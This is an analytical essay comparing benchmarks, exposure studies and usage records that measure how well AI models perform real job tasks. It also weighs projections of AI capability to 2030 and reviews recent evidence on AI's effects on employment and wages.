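The middle group comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from July 2026. Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5 that month, but the Center now gives 15.8%. The last four scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model it released on 9 November 2026.

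Anthropic doesn't identify the judges in its table, and the choice of judge could matter a great deal. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed only 6.3%. For one project, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the room, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. Spotting this required opening the 3D file, which the AI judge could not do reliably.

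An AI judge of that kind probably didn't produce Anthropic's scores. Such a judge overestimated recent models by a factor of two to three, so if one had produced Anthropic's scores, Fable 5.1's real score would be around 6% to 9%, well below the 15.8% that people gave its predecessor.

### Whether the freelance scores show a tide or a wave

The best agent's success rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year, about a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. In the MIT study, frontier models' odds of success grow by about half each year. At that pace, the same rise would take around eight years.

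Some of the increase comes from a better setup. In 2025, GPT-5 completed four projects with one set of tools and two with another. For the July 2026 update, the Center gave each model a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second AI agent that criticised each result and sent it back for revision. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Nobody has published results for the same model with both the old and new setups, so it is uncertain how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models.

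The latest jump is harder to attribute to equipment. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, reported on Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks later with more than twice the success rate. Anthropic ran most models at their highest effort setting but ran Fable 5.2 one setting below its highest, so extra effort doesn't explain the gain. If the rest of the setup was the same, nearly all of the gain came from the model.

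A crashing wave, in the MIT paper's sense, requires success to fall steeply as tasks get longer. The Center grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers and found that success rates instead were flat or rose slightly with length. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game.

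This is important support for the MIT study's flat curve. The freelancers reported times for work they had actually done, and the agents had no word limit, so two of the main suspicions about the MIT measurement don't apply here. But GPT-5.5 completed only 15 projects and Fable 5 only 38, too few to measure a slope precisely. A flat average over many kinds of work could also hide a steep curve within one of them, and the Center itself accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in areas such as coding.

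The gains may still be concentrated in certain kinds of work. In Anthropic's table, Fable's score for reading charts by eye rose from 44.8% to 73.4% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, while its score for general office work, on a test called AA-Briefcase, rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%. Freelance projects often depend on seeing whether a drawing or an animation looks right. A sharp improvement in vision could have made many visual projects possible at once, with much less effect on a lawyer's or an administrator's written work. A breakdown by type of project for both versions would show whether it did.

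For a freelance designer, the result is close to the abrupt change that Mertens and colleagues associate with steep curves, even though this curve is flat. The designer could have had some warning, though, because the quality of the agents' work was improving before much of it became good enough to sell. Mazeika and colleagues also had people compare the agents' results with one another and turned these comparisons into chess-style ratings, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. In 2025 the agents' ratings ranged from 411 to 509. Newer models generally rated higher, although all of them failed almost every project.

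### Office work at one organisation

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used tasks that require a model to gather context and use several tools, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They judged the results by the standards they apply to people. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the test covered 11 tasks and six models, and sums up the outcome as "not yet".

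Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. Epoch's figure measures something different from the MIT study's 60%. It is the share of points that a model earned on a marking scheme, so a model could score 65% on all 11 tasks without producing anything that Epoch would publish. For example, a chart with the right data, an unreadable legend and the wrong colours deserves some credit, but a designer still has to fix it. In the MIT study, such work would get a rating of 4 to 6 and count as a failure.

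A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested those two newer models and four others. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

Eleven tasks from one research group are a tiny sample of office work. But Epoch's judges knew what their own organisation accepts, including unwritten preferences that a new designer takes months to learn, while the MIT evaluators had to imagine a manager at a workplace they had never seen.

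Difficulty in operating software is probably no longer the main obstacle. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use. The business professor Ethan Mollick tried the model before its release and found its remaining weaknesses harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models. He also points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. None of these tests includes a designer visiting a client's shop, arguing for a bolder colour or checking the first copies off the press.

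### Exposure ratings

Exposure studies cover whole occupations by collecting opinions about each task instead of samples of completed work. In the best known, from 2024, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 read O*NET's descriptions and judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. The GPT-4 screen in the MIT study works in much the same way, but with a lower threshold for time saved.

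The answers depend heavily on what the raters assume about the software built around the models. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models with simple interfaces could affect more than half of the tasks in about 1.8% of jobs. When they also counted existing and likely future software built around the models, the share rose to just over 46%.

For example, a model with only a chat window can draft a designer's notes for the printer, but it needs a connection to layout software before it can save much time on designing a menu. Only a small part of the designer's job therefore counts as exposed to AI if the model is limited to chat, but most of it does if the model can use the software.

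Exposure ratings can cover work that the MIT study had to leave out, including tasks that depend on tools not yet on the market. They also show how much of an occupation the MIT success rates apply to.

But an exposure rating is an untested forecast. If a rater wrongly believes that a model can check a design for copyright problems, the mistake won't show up in the data. The MIT researchers took tasks that had passed such a screen and found that about 40% of the models' answers weren't usable as delivered. A rating also stays the same until someone redoes it, so it can't show the yearly progress that the MIT study measures.

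### Usage records

AI companies can also draw evidence from their customers' conversations. Researchers at Anthropic (Appel et al.) and Microsoft (Tomlinson et al.) matched these conversations to O*NET's descriptions of work, as Mertens and colleagues note in their review of related research. Anthropic publishes its results as the Economic Index.

Tomlinson's group analysed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and separated what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. For example, if a designer asks why the reds on a menu look brown in print, the designer is trying to prepare artwork, while the chatbot is explaining and advising. Simply matching conversations to tasks could easily count this as AI doing design, which would exaggerate its role.

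In March 2026 Anthropic combined the two approaches in a measure called "observed exposure". A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. Uses in which Claude does the task by itself get more weight. Anthropic found that actual use covered only a fraction of what was possible in theory.

Usage records come from real work, with incomplete instructions and users who can ask again when an answer is poor. They show where people find AI worth using, which capability tests can't. The MIT researchers supplied the information for each exercise and paid people to read the answers, so their results can't show whether a busy designer would find AI worth using.

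The records are much weaker evidence of quality. A long conversation might mean the AI was helpful or kept getting the answer wrong. Low use might reflect an employer's ban, a high price or habit, even where the model would do well. Each AI company also sees only its own customers, so a designer who uses another company's image generator is missing from Claude's records. And a conversation about a logo may come from a café owner who would never have hired a designer.

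Usage and success rates are more informative together. If models often succeed at a task but few people use them for it, the obstacle may be cost, regulation or information that is hard to bring together. If people use AI heavily for a task where it often falls short, they may be content with drafts they need to edit, which count as failures in the MIT success rate.

### Why the numbers differ so much

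| Measure | Material | Judges | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study | Written exercises from 6,648 O*NET tasks | Usually one worker per exercise | Usable without edits | 60% for all models; above 70% for frontier models on 1.5-hour tasks in 2025 |
| GDPval | Files from 44 occupations | Experts comparing unlabelled work | As good as an expert's | 47.6% in the 2025 paper; 70.9% for GPT-5.2 |
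| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Three people per project | As good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a client | 2.5% in October 2025; 41.3% in November 2026 |
| Epoch's test | 11 tasks from its own work | Epoch | What it expects of employees | 65% of points for the leaders in October 2026; no model met the standard |
| Exposure ratings | Task descriptions | People and GPT-4 | Halves the time at equal quality | Over half of tasks in 1.8% of jobs, or 46% with added software |
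| Usage records | Conversations with chatbots | None | People use AI for the task | A fraction of what is theoretically possible |

Improvements in AI models between tests explain little of this spread. Models from the summer of 2025 scored about 65% to 70% on the MIT exercises, up to 47.6% on GDPval and no more than 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

GDPval's higher standard explains most of its gap with the MIT study, but a higher standard can't explain the freelance results in the same way. In the MIT study, 27% of answers got even the highest rating, for work better than an average employee's, although some of the models tested were very weak.

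In 2025, the freelance projects differed from the rest because they required a complete set of working files, often visual ones. An agent that wrote a good script for the tree-care advertisement but animated it badly failed the whole project. In the MIT study, the script could have been a separate exercise and counted as a success.

Written exercises therefore represent a job to the extent that it consists of writing. They are a reasonable guide for an administrator who drafts letters and schedules all day. The Remote Labor Index is a much better guide for a graphic designer, and in 2025 the MIT success rate would have made AI look far more capable of replacing a designer than it was. That gap has narrowed quickly. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, where finished commissions had to match a professional's, which is not far below the 57.4% that older models scored on the written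 side of arts and design work.

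## Whether the projection to 2030 will hold

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will succeed at most written job tasks 88–97% of the time. The projection extends the trend they measured from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, so it assumes that progress will continue at the same speed for more than four years. They suspect that progress will slow, but much of what has happened since August 2025 suggests that it has sped up.

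### The arithmetic

The projection comes from the trend equation for frontier models, with the revised estimates filled in:

log-odds of success = 0.438 + 0.411 × R − 0.308 × log₁₀(T)

R is the model's release date in years since January 2023, and T is the task duration in minutes. Using minutes instead of hours changes the first number but not the slope.

For a model released in January 2030, R is 7, so the release date adds 2.877 to the log-odds. A task length of 90 minutes subtracts 0.308 × 1.954, or 0.602. The resulting log-odds are 2.713, or odds of about 15 to 1, which is a success rate of 94%. The same calculation gives about 60% for models released in the second quarter of 2024 and 71% for those released in August 2025.

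| Task duration | April 2024 | August 2025 | December 2026 | January 2028 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 67% | 78% | 86% | 90% | 96% |
| 90 minutes | 59% | 71% | 81% | 87% | 94% |
| 5 days | 44% | 58% | 70% | 79% | 89% |

The study counts a day as 24 hours, so a five-day task is 120 hours of work, or three ordinary working weeks. About 98% of the tasks fall between the top and bottom rows. Those rows give a range of 89–96% for January 2030, compared with the published 88–97%. Tasks of one minute and two weeks would give 96.5% and 88%, so the published range may include slightly shorter and longer tasks.

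Within the margin of error on the yearly gain, the 90-minute figure ranges only from 93% to 95%. But that margin accounts for noise in the ratings, not for the chance that the trend changes.

Because the yearly gain is constant in log-odds, it adds about 9 percentage points when the success rate is 60% but only 2 when it is 94%. The remaining failures still shrink by about a third each year.

For work of at least average quality (a rating of 8 or more), the "rising tide" study projects success rates of 85–96% by 2030 and near-perfect success by 2035, though it describes the later date as much less certain. If the log-odds of success at that standard rise by about 0.4 a year, the 2035 range is roughly 98% to 99.5%, so models would still fail about one in 50 of the longest tasks. The last few percentage points take so long because a steady rise in log-odds adds less to the success rate as it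 nears 100%.

### Why the authors call it an upper bound

Mertens and colleagues describe the projection as an upper bound because it depends on growth that may be hard to sustain. AI companies have already increased the computing power they use to train frontier models by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive. Physical limits may slow hardware improvements. The authors also suggest that algorithms may be improving more slowly than before.

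For the last point, the rising-tide study cites *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which Thompson and Rosenfeld also co-wrote. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual inventions from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform as well. Most of the inventions had cut the computing power needed by less than half. Even with estimates from other studies added, the total efficiency gain for small models was less than a hundredfold.

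Much of the rest came from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network. The advantage of transformers grows with the size of the training run. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. When the researchers extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2023, this switch and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale.

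If this is right, slower growth in computing power would also reduce the benefit from better algorithms. That is a good reason to worry about the projection, but it doesn't show that algorithmic progress has already slowed. The evidence is also indirect, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the big models in the MIT study, and the history ends in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length.

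*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme version of this idea to examine what happens if AI takes over AI research. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used for training. If capability is A × T, algorithms a hundred times better give a hundred times the capability. Capability could instead be the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If both are 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 1,000 doesn't change that unless T also rises. The paper also gives a more hopeful explanation of the historical pattern. Researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large training runs because computing power was growing.

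A slowdown would matter more for some questions than for others. The table below shows projected success rates for January 2030 under different yearly gains from August 2025 onward.

| Yearly gain after August 2025 | 6 minutes | 90 minutes | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 71% | 58% |
| Half the measured pace | 90% | 86% | 77% |
| Measured pace | 96% | 94% | 89% |
| Twice the measured pace | 99% | 99% | 98% |

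If models improved at half the projected pace, they would still succeed at 86% of 90-minute tasks, compared with the projected 94%. An employer who mainly wants useful drafts might hardly notice the difference. But the failure rate would be 14% instead of 6%, which matters a great deal to anyone hoping to stop checking the work.

### The argument that growth is already levelling off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute METR's claim that time horizons grow exponentially. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, fell on 6 June 2025.

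This kind of curve reaches half its maximum at the inflection point, so from there the horizon could only double once more. The MIT projection also assumes exponential growth, with its frontier models' horizon doubling every 2.7 months. One doubling adds only 0.09 to the log-odds of success. If the same curve applied to the MIT exercises, success on 90-minute tasks would rise from 70% in June 2025 to about 72% and stay there.

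The S-curve matched the past horizons better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise this error, which depends mostly on the newest models because their horizons are so much longer. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so GPT-2's two seconds counted as much as GPT-5's two hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and describe a plateau as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact.

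They also offer an explanation in which a model's overall ability is its basic ability multiplied by its ability to reason, and each follows its own S-curve. As one levels off, growth in the other can keep the product looking exponential for years. They estimate inflection points of November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, progress will stop unless researchers find another breakthrough as important as reasoning.

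Later models have not followed the simple S-curve. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which puts the curve's maximum below five hours. Even the low end of Claude Opus 4.6's wide margin of error is above that maximum. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out that the next model after the analysis was already well above the curve. The two-part version predicted nearly the same growth as METR did until July 2026 and a plateau after that, but Kinniment and colleagues were still reporting rapid improvement in November.

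Curve fitting can't answer the open question about the next breakthrough. Astral Codex Ten's rule for trends that nobody understands is to expect them to last about as long again as they already have. If the trend began in 2019, the rule gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years. Applied from December 2026, it gives about a 28% chance of a change before January 2030. But if the trend began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, that chance is nearly 60%. The rule is a useful reply to anyone who is sure that progress is about to stop, but it doesn't guarantee the MIT projection.

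### Why the projection may be too slow

The frontier trend covers six quarters and 20 models, none released after August 2025. The projection extends it for almost three times as long. The models answered once and without tools, so the trend leaves out any gains from searching, running code and checking their own work.

Reasoning models also arrived during the six quarters. The frontier lists include none for 2024, but o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 appear in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

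A single straight line through both periods could therefore be wrong in either direction. If much of the measured gain was the one-time jump, the line is too steep to extend to 2030. If reasoning models also improve faster on job tasks, the line averages a slow period with a fast one and is too shallow. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so progress may not have accelerated as much on work that a computer can't easily check, such as a staff schedule or a training plan.

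GDPval is closer to ordinary office work. Its best score rose from 47.6% to 70.9% in about four months, a gain of about 1.0 in log-odds that would take 2.4 years at the MIT study's pace. Part of the gain may come from better file formatting, which the MIT exercises don't test, but the difference in pace is very large. The rise in the Remote Labor Index also suggests faster progress than the MIT study found.

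AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation that included interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which weakens the argument that a lack of computing power will soon hold progress back.

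The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. When other companies' models are included, it falls to 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central finding.

If the yearly gain on the MIT exercises doubled from December 2026, success on 90-minute tasks would reach 94% in mid-2028, about a year and a half earlier than projected. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers a more extreme case, in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI. A simple extrapolation of that process leads to superintelligence within a year.

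The main reason for doubt is that nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. In METR's November tests, models did much worse on work that needed judgement. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports. But the MIT tasks are easier than the ones those models did badly on. Writing an adequate hotel schedule, for example, takes much less judgement than designing a new AI test that METR's researchers would want to use. "Upper bound" was a reasonable description given data that ended in August 2025, but progress measured since then makes it doubtful.

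### AI 2027 and other faster forecasts

Mertens and colleagues note that the progress they measured is slower than in AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. In it, AI takes over all programming at a leading AI company and then becomes superintelligent during 2027.

The forecasts behind the AI 2027 scenario have changed several times. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, an update moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. Even at 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029, before the MIT projection's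 date of 2030, although they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it.

Their forecasts then became shorter again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly. The three also began to rely less on METR's time horizons, because nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers.

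The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The METR report on Anthropic influenced them most. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now infer from that report.

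These forecasts conflict with the MIT trend. An AI that could do all white-collar work would fail very few written exercises, but the trend implies that models released in January 2028 would still fail 13% of the 90-minute exercises and 21% of the five-day ones. Amodei's prediction that AI could outdo almost everyone shortly after 2027 conflicts with the trend for the same reason.

The latest forecast relies heavily on one company's partly secret data, and its authors moved their dates out to 2034 and back to 2027 in a short time, so the new dates are not settled. But progress had become faster than their forecasting model predicted, and the MIT researchers made their projection without any data from that period of faster progress.

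### What a different curve can check

Mertens and colleagues tested whether the projection depends on their choice of a logistic curve. They tried a complementary log-log curve, which comes from a different account of failure. If fatal errors arrive at a steady rate as work goes on, or at a rate that changes smoothly, the chance of success is

p = exp(−C × T^κ)

where C sets how common the errors are and κ how quickly they build up with task duration. The researchers report similar projections with this curve.

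The choice between a logistic curve and a complementary log-log curve makes little difference to the projection. If both pass through the same success rates for a 90-minute task in April 2024 and August 2025, the logistic curve reaches 94% in January 2030 and the complementary log-log curve reaches 92%.

But each curve assumes that progress continues at a constant yearly rate on its own scale and that success eventually approaches 100%. The check therefore can't detect a slowdown, an acceleration or a ceiling below 100%.

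A lower ceiling is quite likely, because evaluators make mistakes. If they reject 10% of adequate answers, even a perfect model would score only 90%, below the projected 94%. A logistic curve with a 90% ceiling can pass through the same two early points and reach only 88% in 2030. That curve is hard to tell from the published one using data that stops at around 71%, but its final value would reflect the evaluators' mistakes more than AI's abilities.

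### A test that is already possible

The researchers collected ratings until July 2026, but all the answers came from the original 41 models. By early December, the group had published no ratings of newer models. A new survey could test the projection before 2030.

For frontier models released in December 2026, the trend predicts 81% success on 90-minute exercises. If progress had stopped after August 2025, the figure would still be 71%. It would be 76% at half the measured pace and 88% at twice the pace. A survey of ten new models with about 1,500 ratings for each, as in the first survey, would have a sampling error of roughly one percentage point, which is small enough to distinguish these cases.

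A result below about 78% would count against the projection, because the yearly gain would have fallen to less than two thirds of its earlier value. A result above about 84% would mean that progress was at least 1.4 times as fast as the researchers assumed and their upper bound was too low. The five-day exercises would provide a second test. If models reached 81% on the 90-minute exercises but were far from 70% on the five-day ones, the slope would have changed, and the projection would be wrong for long tasks even though the overall pace was right.

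The new survey should use the same instructions, the same 700-word limit and no tools, so that its results are comparable with the old ones. A separate set of answers from models with tools could show how much the original setup understates what models can do. Evaluators may expect more now that they have used better AI, which would make progress look slower than it is. Including some of the 2025 answers would reveal this, because any drop in the ratings of unchanged answers must come from the evaluators. Answers written by experienced workers would show how close to 100% a competent person gets, and so whether a plateau at 90% was due to the models' limits or the evaluators' standards.

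## What rising capability means for jobs

Before a model that can do a task replaces anyone, the employer has to find that using it costs less than paying people, and then decide who does the rest of the work. Customers may also buy more if prices fall. Employment falls only if the employer still needs fewer people after these changes. Mertens and colleagues measured whether models can do the tasks and left the later steps to others, including other researchers at MIT FutureTech.

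### When automation pays

Thompson and Saccocio argue that cost, not ability alone, decides whether AI automates a task. They base this on an earlier study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) identified 414 tasks in US businesses that a vision system might do, such as checking that trays contain the right items. They asked people who knew the tasks how accurate a system would have to be, and estimated what it would cost to build one and run it for five years. At the prices of the time, the work worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for these tasks.

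One of their examples is a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000. Checking ingredients takes about 6% of a baker's time, so automating it would save roughly $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. A factory that bakes tens of millions of loaves could save much more for the same cost.

Much of the expense comes from adapting a general system to a particular workplace, which Martin Fleming and colleagues call the "last mile" in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* (2024). They estimate that even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. But if suppliers served whole industries at competitive prices, vision tasks accounting for up to 88% of the pay for such work would be worth automating.

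Language models are closer to the second case. Millions of customers share the same model, pay for what they use and give it instructions in ordinary English. The 23% figure is therefore probably too low for written work. A firm still has to connect the model to its records, satisfy regulators and train its staff. The MIT exercises did not include these costs because they supplied all the information.

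Suppose a written task takes an hour by hand and labor costs $40 an hour. With an AI model, a worker spends 15 minutes reviewing each answer and redoes the failures from scratch. At a 60% success rate, the firm saves 21 minutes, or $14, per task on average. To recover a $50,000 setup cost within two years, it needs about 1,790 such tasks a year.

| Success rate | Saving per task | Tasks needed a year, $50,000 set-up | Tasks needed a year, $10,000 set-up |
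|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $14 | 1,790 | 360 |
| 70% | $18 | 1,390 | 280 |
| 80% | $22 | 1,140 | 230 |
| 90% | $26 | 960 | 190 |

On the MIT trend, models take more than four years to go from 60% to 90%, which cuts the number of tasks needed by a little under half. A software company that sells a ready-made connection for $10,000 cuts that number by four fifths as soon as the product comes out. For firms like these, the price of setting up AI matters more than several years of progress in the models.

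Once a firm adopts AI, it also has to decide how much of the task to automate. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, point out that good accuracy is often cheap but near-perfect accuracy is very expensive, so it can be more economical to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. In their model of vision tasks, automation is worthwhile for about 11% of the relevant pay when each firm builds its own system, and most of the saving comes from partial automation.

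The researchers conclude that people and AI will often share tasks permanently. But they also find that when one system serves every firm in the economy, far more automation becomes cost-effective, and firms that adopt it typically automate most of the task. Language models already have customers across the economy, so people and AI may not share tasks for as long as the firm-level results suggest.

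### What happens to the rest of the job

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, yet radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with patients' histories, judge urgency and sign reports. An aging population also needs more scans.

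Rising demand can offset large labor savings. If AI cuts the work per scan by 20%, a hospital still needs the same number of radiologists if it does 25% more scans. Whether demand grows that much depends on the product. Lower prices may lead people to have more scans, but few firms would want 25% more payroll records.

Pay can also change in either direction. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the direction depends on how much expertise the remaining tasks require. In their model, everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't. Removing the easier tasks therefore leaves fewer people qualified, so wages rise and employment falls. Removing the expert tasks has the opposite effects.

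They tested this using data on 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. To measure expertise, they searched task descriptions for uncommon words that mostly occur in one field, such as engineering or plumbing. They compared official task lists from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost or gained.

| Occupation | Tasks that computers mainly took | Employment, 1980 to 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 to 2018 |
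|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | Easier ones, such as basic bookkeeping | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | More expert ones, such as checking prices against rules | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Computers could take over much of the routine work of both bookkeepers and inventory clerks, so a simple exposure rating would have predicted the same outcome for both. Bookkeepers were left with more problem-solving, and inventory clerks with more counting and stocking. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that bookkeepers' employment could also have fallen because more productive bookkeepers met all the demand for bookkeeping.

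They also found that occupations shrank when they lost tasks overall, regardless of how much expertise those tasks required. In a rising tide, AI may take over both easy and expert written tasks in the same occupation. An occupation made up mostly of such tasks could then lose employment without any gain in pay.

The flat success–duration curve doesn't show which tasks will be automated first, because a longer task doesn't necessarily require more expertise. A specialist may need five minutes for a difficult diagnosis, while an assistant may spend a day copying addresses. Both MIT studies use O*NET's task descriptions, so researchers could calculate whether models succeed more often at the expert tasks or the easier ones within each occupation. That would predict wages better than the average success rate does.

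As long as people have to check AI's work, an expert task may still require expertise after AI takes it over. Someone who can't write a contract will probably miss a dangerous clause in one. Expert qualifications would lose their value, and the higher pay they bring, only once employers trusted the model enough to stop checking its work or to let less qualified people check it.

### What the employment data show

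The most detailed evidence of harm comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP covering millions of US workers through June 2026. They compared employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, by age group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses.

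The 19% is a gap between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, a 19% gap would mean employment in the exposed ones had fallen by 11%. The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI, an objection raised in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). Something else must have started that earlier decline, although AI could still have made it worse.

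*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, is consistent with these findings. New graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. Some of the loss in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors, which employment figures alone would not show.

Studies of whole labor markets have mostly found little.

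| Evidence | Coverage | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) | US occupations up to 2025 | AI exposure unrelated to changes in employment or unemployment |
| Two studies cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) | Denmark and the United States | No discernible link between AI exposure or adoption and overall employment |
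| Bharat Chandar's 2025 study, cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) | US household survey | No systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations |
| Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* | 321 US occupations, 2015 to 2025 | No detectable effect on employment, but slower real wage growth where people used AI heavily |

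Chandar also co-wrote the payroll study, and his two results are consistent. If people aged 22 to 25 made up 8% of an occupation, a 19% gap among them would amount to about 1.5% of its jobs. A national survey could easily miss a change that small. The Yale figures also stop in 2025, while the payroll gap kept widening into 2026.

The wage result is less secure. Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, interpret it as employers keeping the gains from AI through lower pay. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) also links exposure to slower wage growth and not to employment. But it found a weaker version of the same pattern between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI. Exposed occupations tend to be better paid, and their wages may have been growing more slowly in percentage terms anyway.

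Employers' accounts are more positive. *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (Kentucky Chamber, 2026) describes a Strada Institute survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% reduced it. These are percentages of employers, not jobs. If 46 small firms each hired one more graduate and 13 large firms each hired ten fewer, there would be 84 fewer jobs for graduates.

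### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. The chart in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) shows actual employment of about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million on that trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are growth that the trend predicted but that didn't happen.

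The researchers attribute the shortfall to people "not being hired in the first place" rather than to layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the whole economy, that share hardly changed.

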